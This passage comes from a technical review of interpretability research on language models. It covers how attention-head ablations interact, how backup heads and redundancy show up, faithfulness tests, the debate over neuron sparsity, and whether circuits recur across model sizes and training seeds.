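Their measurements follow this pattern. They computed both effects for every attention head and compared the two rankings:

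| Task | Change in the counterfactual prompt | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Completing a span of years | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
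| Completing a span of years | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and most heads have effects close to zero on IOI, so part of the disagreement may concern heads that hardly matter. But the rankings also disagree about the heads that researchers know best. These are the results for IOI in GPT-2 small with unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

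| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 63 | 5 |

Noising ranks one of the three name movers third from last among 144 heads, because the model does better on average without it. Denoising finds the name movers easily, since each can write "Mary" to the output by itself, but it misses most of the earlier heads. For example, restoring head 5.5 in a prompt about three other people supplies the signal that a name has occurred twice, but the name movers can't use it to select Mary over John because neither name is in that prompt.

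A researcher could avoid most of this disagreement by using a closer counterfactual, but would then miss part of the circuit. With swapped names, noising ranks all four induction heads, including head 5.5, outside the top 26. The swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same position, so patching from it doesn't disrupt how the model detects the repeat. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the interaction instead of trying to remove it.

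That advice is sound, but a low correlation between NIE and PIE doesn't make a noising result wrong. The two measure different things, and the NIE is the right measure of what the model loses without head 9.6. INT also describes how a head interacts with everything else that differs between the two prompts, rather than with another particular head. Testing whether the effects of single ablations add up therefore requires ablating heads together.

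### What happens when heads go together

For two heads, the joint damage is

$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B + I_{AB}$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the interaction between them. Larger sets have one such term for every pair, every trio and so on. The sign needs care, because it is the reverse of INT's sign in both toy cases. When either head is enough, the single damages are 0 and 0 and the joint damage is 1, so $I_{AB}$ is +1. When the task needs both heads, the single damages are 1 and 1 but the joint damage is still only 1, so $I_{AB}$ is −1.

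*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating all the attention heads in GPT-2 small does less damage than ablating only some of them. Patching all 144 heads from prompts with unrelated names lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Patching only the circuit did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Patching only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so if the effects added up, patching all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19.

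When every head carries values from a prompt about other people, the end of the prompt has no information about Mary or John, so the logit difference should be close to zero. Ablating only the circuit therefore seems to lower it to about −1, meaning that the wrong name gets the higher logit. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. By the damage measure, the circuit would account for 129% of the behaviour, which is a good reason not to read damage as a share of the behaviour.

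Ablating a smaller group of parts together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the single effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small together with the eight backups and found 1.9 times the sum of the individual damages. On the task with years, the damage is 0.37 from ablating MLP 1 and 0.52 from ablating MLP 2, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating both causes damage of 1.11, more than the sum. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and ablated the top ten heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for the other two.

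When heads work in sequence, ablating them together does less damage than the sum of their separate damages. In the IOI circuit, this holds for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies it with information. Ablating heads 8.6 and 5.5 separately does 1.21 and 1.08 of damage, but ablating both does only 1.79 instead of 2.30. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports the same pattern for larger groups. It splits a group of heads into the five strongest induction heads and the rest. In the four models where ablating those five alone mattered, the damages from ablating each part summed to well over the damage from ablating the whole group.

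A head's INT is a poor indicator of which other heads it interacts with. Three backup heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have a negative INT, as expected, but the damage from ablating them hardly changes when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet the damage from ablating it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers. Head 11.2 lowers the score by 0.36 when the name movers are present but raises it by 0.24 when they are removed.

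Effects sometimes fail to add up because of the metric used. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing head 1.31 lowers mathematics accuracy by 81.2 points, about as much as zeroing head 1.29. Ablating both can't lower it by twice as much, because accuracy can't fall below zero. The two effects might add up much better if measured in log-probability.

### Benchmarks without interactions

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from a short algorithm, because the mechanism is known exactly. Many build them with a compiler called Tracr. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed INT for all 129 compiled programs in one public collection. In 99 of them, INT was within 0.00001 of zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

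This is because a model built by Tracr, unlike a trained model, stores each variable of the algorithm in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So two variables can interact only where an operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts.

A method that assumes additive effects can therefore score very well on these compiled models and still miss the backup components in GPT-2 small. High scores on compiled models are still a useful minimum requirement, but they provide little evidence of how well a method handles redundancy. A benchmark for that would need programs with deliberately redundant parts.

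### Testing sets of heads

Ablating every subset of the heads in question measures their interactions exactly. Three heads have eight subsets, counting the empty one. Ten heads have 1,024, which is few enough to test in a small model, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

Gong and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by testing only for interactions with a set of heads that the researcher names. Their program measures each remaining head's effect twice, once with that set intact and once with it ablated, and scores the head by how much its effect grows. When the set is the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations for the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small, whereas testing all pairs of heads would take 10,296. The score includes the head's interactions with every combination of the named heads, not just with each one separately.

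They tested whether the ranking separates the eight known backups from the other heads, using ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, the score fell to about 0.40. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. A drawback is that the method requires knowing which set of heads to specify.

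In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the connections each search finds. A connection found only by noising is one of several that the receiving component needs together (an AND gate). A connection found only by denoising is one of several interchangeable connections (an OR gate). A connection found by both searches adds its own contribution.

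Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much harm as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little harm. For the additive type, removing two did clearly more harm than removing one. Sorting connections into these three types is useful but coarse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that gates can describe how the S-inhibition heads reinforce the earlier heads that supply them, but not how the S-inhibition heads make the negative name movers more harmful.

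### Shapley values

A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the total score among the heads. Start with every head off and switch the heads on one at a time in some order. Each head's gain is the rise in the score when it comes on. Its Shapley value is the average gain over all possible orders. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied this to attention heads, with the formula

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A \in P}\big[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\big]$$

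where $P$ contains one set $A$ for each order, namely the heads already on when head $h$ comes on, and $V$ is the score minus the score with all heads off.

Suppose a task is worth 6 points, and the model needs head C together with either A or B.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
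| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Removing heads A, B and C one at a time gives damages of 0, 0 and 6, so A and B look useless. Their Shapley values are 1, 1 and 4, so A and B are no longer at zero, and the values always sum to the total damage from removing all three. However, a head that added 1 point regardless of the others would also have a Shapley value of 1, so the method takes interactions into account without showing which heads interact.

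Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of heads, which for 144 heads means $2^{144}$ (about $2 \times 10^{43}$) evaluations. In practice, researchers sample orders in which to turn the heads off. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) describes two shortcuts. One stops following an order once fewer than half of the heads are on, and the other stops sampling a head once the sign of its value is clear. The first shortcut is sensible because a model with most of its heads off can do very little, but the resulting average is not exactly a Shapley value.

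### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, look for the interactions themselves. In their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random masks, each of which zeroes about half of the 96 heads, and record the model's accuracy on 120 history questions under each mask.
2. Fit a set of small decision trees that together predict accuracy from the mask. A tree that first asks whether head A is on and then whether head B is on can represent an interaction between them.
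3. Convert the trees into a list of single effects and interactions, and keep the largest.
4. Use the list to work out which heads to keep if the model can have only a given number of them.

Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds, so the 5,000 masks took about two and a half hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Testing all 32 layers in groups of three would take about a day.

Switching off half of the heads makes backups easier to find. If either of two heads is enough on its own, only masks that remove both will show an effect, and about a quarter of these masks do. The random-mask study of the same model switched off 2% of the 1,024 heads at a time, so fewer than one mask in 2,500 would remove a given pair. Because the study used only 100 masks, its regression had almost no chance of detecting such a pair, whatever formula it fitted.

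Butler and colleagues repeated the experiment for early, middle and late layers. The models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more of the 111 held-out questions correctly than those pruned with the Lasso or with the best of 5,000 random masks. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the consistency of the result is more convincing than any one comparison. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the effects in later layers.

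The procedure may cause part of the interaction within layers. After zeroing some heads in a layer, the program scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate, doubling it if half were zeroed. A head's contribution therefore depends on how many other heads in its layer are zeroed, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. The program did this in both early and late layers, so the scaling doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth.

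The decision trees also rely on the assumption that when a group of parts has a large interaction, smaller groups of those parts have sizeable effects too. Butler and colleagues found that this held well for words in film reviews and patches of images, but they do not report checking it for attention heads. They say the method works less well when the assumption fails.

### The case for measuring heads singly

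Bair and colleagues reply that they do not need to model interactions, because their aim is to find a few heads whose removal ruins a skill. They ran ProxySPEX on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 masks and ablated the five heads it ranked highest, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. Ablating the heads that their own method found with 300 masks lowered it by 41.1 points.

This comparison doesn't settle much, because neither search was a good test of what interactions add. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of masks, but it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that Bair and colleagues already knew to matter most for arithmetic. Their own method had to search the whole model.

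Better support comes from a paper critical of single-head patching, *Slaying the Hydra*, in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with JuntaLearner, a method they built to take interactions into account. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads and can hold later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. On IOI, holding later heads fixed changes the ranking as intended. The backups score 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 under ordinary patching, but 0.60 and 1.16 with later heads fixed. Yet, as the kill scores showed, the top heads from single-head patching removed almost as much of the behaviour as JuntaLearner's did. Interactions can therefore change the ranking considerably even when the top heads from single-head patching are almost as damaging to remove.

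Adding up the effects of single parts can predict a joint ablation better when those effects are estimated from joint ablations rather than measured one at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, scored each of 22,720 filters in an image classifier and predicted the result of removing a random 5% of them by adding up the scores. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.34 when the scores came from single ablations, and 0.65 when they came from a regression on many random joint ablations. A sum can thus be a fair approximation if its terms describe what parts do on average while others are missing, although a correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

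First-order methods are enough for a claim about how much damage removing certain heads together does, provided the researcher measures that damage directly. Bair and colleagues did, so their results would hold even if the additivity assumption they used to find the heads were false. But first-order methods can't rule out that a low-ranked head is a backup.

Once the sweep and the joint ablation are done, a researcher can check without further runs how far to trust the sum of the single damages, by comparing it with the joint damage. If the joint damage is much larger, some of the heads compensate for each other when only one is ablated, and there may be others like them outside the list. A second sweep by denoising doubles the compute and would catch heads such as name mover 9.6, which the first sweep ranks near the bottom.

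## How small a part of the model is enough

Denoising measures how much of a behaviour one head can restore by itself. A faithfulness test does the same for a set of components by ablating everything else. If the model still does the task, the set is sufficient for it. The five heads that Bair and colleagues linked to mathematics in each model are necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher can't tell from a list of important parts how much of the model a task needs.

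### Why keeping and removing can disagree

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which the research lab Transluce first published in November 2025, runs both tests. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $S$ keep their own outputs and all other candidates take their mean values. With $M$ for all candidates, $\varnothing$ for none, $C$ for the circuit and $\bar C$ for the candidates outside it, the two measures are

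$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second name is awkward, since a low value is the good one: it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Here are three invented cases in which the intact model scores 4.0 and the model with everything ablated scores 0:

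| | Circuit alone | Rest alone | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit does all the work | 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rest contains a second copy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The circuit needs help from the rest | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the second case, the circuit is sufficient for the task, but removing it does not hurt performance. In the third, removing the circuit ruins performance, but keeping only the circuit preserves almost none of it. Head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B, which much of the model's performance depends on, probably fits the third case.

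The Transluce team tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. For each, they ranked MLP neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

"Enough" here means enough in a model whose attention heads all still work. The size of the part also depends on the unit. The team got circuits about 100 times smaller from neurons than from the entries of the MLP's output vector, although both describe the same layer. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to learn computations that line up with individual neurons, while nothing similar favours single entries of the output. A small set of neurons can still have many connections.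 When the team started from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

### One fixed set, or a new set for each token

Those 200 neurons are a fixed set used for the whole task. Other studies keep whichever neurons are most active at each token, so their results support a weaker claim.

Take an MLP with eight neurons and a text of four tokens. On each token, a different pair of neurons does all the work. A program that keeps the two most active neurons per token loses nothing, so a quarter of the neurons seems to be enough. But any fixed pair handles at most one of the four tokens, and only the full set of eight handles them all. In general, if each token used a random share $p$ of the neurons, the share used at least once over $T$ tokens would be

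$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With $p$ at 7.8%, 50 tokens would use 98% of the neurons.

Choosing the neurons afresh each time also makes the test easier, because it replaces only the activations closest to zero, and each replacement changes little. The program must still run the whole layer to find the most active neurons, so an engineer could not delete the others. Some concentration is also automatic. If a layer's activations followed a bell curve around zero, the 7.8% furthest from zero would carry about 38% of the total squared activation.

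### The neuron dispute of autumn 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Cammarata treats this figure as rough, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. For years most researchers had doubted that single neurons were worth interpreting, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers had misread this evidence.

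Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report ablation evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each MLP layer in the model consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. This design lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*).

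The experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. In every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 neurons (7.8%) that were most active for that token and zeroed the rest. This raised the loss on text by 2.9%. If the intact loss were 2 nats per token, the increase would be 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. The weak activations therefore matter, but only a little given how many there are.

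*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply that inneratom-ai (2026) posted later in November, instead fixes the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within that limit. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixture-of-experts models and 17 are dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token.

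The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
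| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase comes from depth. Gemma 3's smallest model has 18 layers and its largest has 62, so the total number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold but the number per layer rose only about sixfold. Setting the limit at a fixed percentage of the loss may also exaggerate the increase. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is fewer nats, which makes the limit stricter.

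Following everything a model does on one token means reading more neurons in a larger model, and 286,000 is far too many for a person. The falling share supports Goodfire's position on how much of its capacity a model uses at once. However, the result weakens any attempt to generalise from 7.8%, because even the largest Gemma 3 model needs nearly three times that share.

The 7.8% excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router. Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule was about 18%. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%. When the program ranked the shared and routed neurons together, 12% was enough. That seems the fairest figure for this model, and it is still only about half of what the largest Gemma 3 model needs.

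Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron responds to both months and colours but the router sends its expert only months, it will look like a month neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting of tokens. This check has not yet been run on the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

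The neuron view has a good defence in mixture-of-experts models, because the router is part of the model. If a neuron never receives a colour, its response to colours doesn't affect what the model does, and "month neuron" correctly describes its role. This argument gives no reason to expect equally selective neurons in a dense model.

A count of neurons also can't fully support the claim in the reply's title. A model might use 5% of its neurons on each token while each of them has ten unrelated jobs, or use half of them while each has only one. The count is evidence about sparsity, but Cammarata's 90% figure is about how many jobs neurons have, and inneratom-ai plans to test it in a separate labelling study. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) defends a middle position on mostly theoretical grounds. It argues that superposition is likely in the residual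 stream, which has a much greater need to compress, but that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features.

### How many neurons a fact depends on

Removing neurons gives different results from keeping them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to test how models recall facts. A model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. Most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable.

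In one of the paper's examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but only one when judged by its output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

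The Transluce team found that changing a single neuron in the same model can change its answer. They used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, where a factor of zero is equivalent to zero ablation. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. For most of the 50 questions, changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

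The two findings are compatible. That neuron influences what *kind* of answer the model gives, and the model can switch from "Austin" to "Texas" without losing the fact that Austin is the capital. Removing the fact may require disabling every route by which the model recalls it, and Shone and Dunlap find several. If each route can supply the answer by itself, a small set will pass the sufficiency test even though a researcher has to disable a large one to remove the fact. The size of the smallest sufficient set is then a poor guide to how hard a fact is to remove.

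### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Instead of looking for small circuits in ordinary models, researchers can train models that have little choice but to form them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. (This is a different kind of sparsity from a mixture of experts, whose weights are almost all non-zero.)

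They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, hold the node at its average over the training text.
3. Train the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to keep the task loss low and the number of active nodes small.
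4. Stop at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing only the circuits severely harmed performance, so they passed both kinds of test.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One of their models has to close a nested list with two brackets. Its circuit tracks nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long lists, as predicted. This is better evidence than the low task loss because the prediction was about the complete model, not the pruned one.

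A researcher has since directly challenged their pruning method by repeating the work on small models trained on simple stories. The results confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning had assembled a mechanism from parts that served other purposes.

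Circuits for real tasks could also mislead about how the full model works. In the original model, one head found the name by attending strongly to it. In the pruned model, the same head attended to all tokens equally, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names. Pruning also changed what other nodes responded to, and one switched from male names to female names.

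The most telling test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second's. The researcher pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits had the wrong rule. When both names had the same gender, they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

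The replication set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so it doesn't show how often the original circuits have these faults. The researcher had switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation also contributes to the faults. Rescaling the final vector hides part of the damage from ablating one head, but it also amplifies the weak signal in a pruned model. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, but improved performance on same-gender sentences in only one of two models.

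None of this is evidence against sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) studies single weights rather than pruned circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have a readable role, far more than in dense ones. Compute is a separate problem, since Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models with similar abilities.

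### What would settle it

A low loss after ablating everything outside a circuit is weak evidence that only the circuit matters, because the effects of the removed components can cancel out. Suppose a circuit contributes 4 to the logit difference, and two components outside it contribute 3 and −3. Ablating both components leaves the logit difference at 4, so they seem not to matter. But ablating only the first lowers it to 1, and ablating only the second raises it to 7. A search through thousands of components for the smallest set with a good score will tend to select sets that rely on cancellations like this one.

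The remedy is to ablate many different subsets of the rest. Computation for a task would then count as concentrated in a set $C$ if

$$\max_{R\subseteq \bar C}\ \big|\,s(M)-s(M\setminus R)\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where $s(M\setminus R)$ is the average score with the subset $R$ ablated and $\varepsilon$ is a limit that the researcher fixes in advance. Nobody can try every subset, but a program can test random ones and search for the most harmful. It should have to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit accidents of single prompts and fail a good circuit.

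For the dispute over neurons, $C$ has to be a fixed list that is chosen on some templates, tested on others, and small relative to the number of other neurons in the same model. The Gemma 3 family would be good for measuring how the list's size changes with model size. If the list for subject–verb agreement stayed at a few hundred neurons from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the computation for that task would be concentrated, even though the number of neurons active on ordinary text rises twentyfold. If the list also grew twentyfold, the small circuits found so far would reflect the size of the models more than how computation is divided within them. Repeating this for many tasks and counting the neurons the lists share would show whether the model has separate small circuits or one common core.

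## Whether a finding carries over to another model

Tracking one list of neurons across the Gemma 3 models would show how a finding changes with size in a single family. Most ablation studies don't make even this comparison. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training, points out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from another random seed, or at an earlier point in training.

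Some researchers expect findings to carry over from one model to another. On this view, called universality, models that learn to predict text develop similar mechanisms, so researchers can discover them in a small model using less compute. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that researchers studying attention heads often assume some universality without stating it, for example when they accept that previous-token heads form in many models. Other researchers think they have to test each model separately. If they are right, they can't build up a catalogue of mechanisms, and have to choose a few important models to study and start again whenever developers replace them.

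### The same heads, the same types or the same algorithm

People who disagree about whether findings carry over between models are partly talking about different things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways two models can match: where a component sits, what it does, how it interacts with other components, when in training it appears, and which region of weight space it occupies. Researchers use ablation studies to make claims about three of these: that two models use the same heads (position), the same types of head (function), or the same algorithm, with each type passing its result to the next (relations).

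Exact head numbers can't be expected to carry over from one model to another. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their blocks of the output projection, doesn't change what the model computes, so nothing in ordinary training favors putting a function in head 6 rather than head 2.

Pythia 160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, and the IOI circuit that Haklay and colleagues list for it contains name movers, S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover. But a head in the same position can have a different role in each model. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in GPT-2 small and a name mover in Pythia 160M, while head 8.10 changes from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. Head 7.9 is an S-inhibition head in both, probably by coincidence.

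### Pythia through training and across sizes

The main evidence for universality dates from 2024, when most circuit researchers studied only fully trained models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI and subject–verb agreement, and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

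In Pythia 160M, individual heads gained and lost roles during training while the model's performance remained stable. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on.

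To test whether the algorithm also remained stable, Tigges and colleagues split IOI into three steps. For each step, they ablated the heads expected to matter and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the step. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the last step. The other scores were generally above 50%, and none shifted sharply during training in any model with at least 160 million parameters.

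The circuit in Pythia 160M has no duplicate token heads, while those in the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads help with IOI in Pythia because they lower the wrong name's logit, but in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's logit. A head type that behaves the same way in two models can therefore have opposite effects on a task. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

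This is good evidence that, within one model family, the algorithm stays the same when the heads implementing it change. But part of the agreement comes from how Tigges and colleagues selected heads. They counted a head only if it behaved as its type should and ablating it lowered the logit difference, so a head that looked like a name mover but contributed nothing could not count against the hypothesis. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, and Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

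### The same training with another seed

EleutherAI's PolyPythias are smaller Pythia models retrained with different random seeds. *The price of knowing how a network computes* compared ten training runs of Pythia 160M on indirect object identification (IOI). For each pair of prompts, the experiment patched a few attention heads at the last token of one prompt with their activations from the other, which repeats a different name and so has a different answer. A set of heads counted as sufficient if patching it switched the model to that answer on more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

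All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads.

The 90% threshold exaggerates these differences, since a head that works on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient and one that works on 89% doesn't. But the best single head worked on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another, a difference that doesn't depend on the threshold. The best head's success rate also changed within a run. In the most closely studied run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while that rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

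GPT-2 small needs three heads by the same test, and each of the five Stanford GPT-2 models needs two. Both counts fall within the range found across seeds of Pythia 160M. If a researcher compares one Pythia model with one GPT-2 model and finds different circuits, the difference may be due to the seed and not the model family.

Head types vary less between seeds in when they appear during training than in which layer they appear. Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. But in the 14-million-parameter model, this attention was strongest in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only attention, so these results don't show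 that the heads have the same function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine seeds of the same small model to study heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, and *Position* reports that the layers containing these heads also vary with the seed.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated heads in six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model, each with a different seed. The model had to recall a code word given earlier in the text. In one run, the model lost most of its accuracy without four selected heads, all in layer 0. In the other five runs, the method selected heads in layers 5 to 7.

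Ablating the second run's heads in the first run's model had almost no effect, but ablating the first run's layer-0 heads in the second run's model lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%. Ablating the second run's own heads in that model lowered accuracy slightly less, to 27.3%. The paper concludes that both runs use the same four layer-0 heads.

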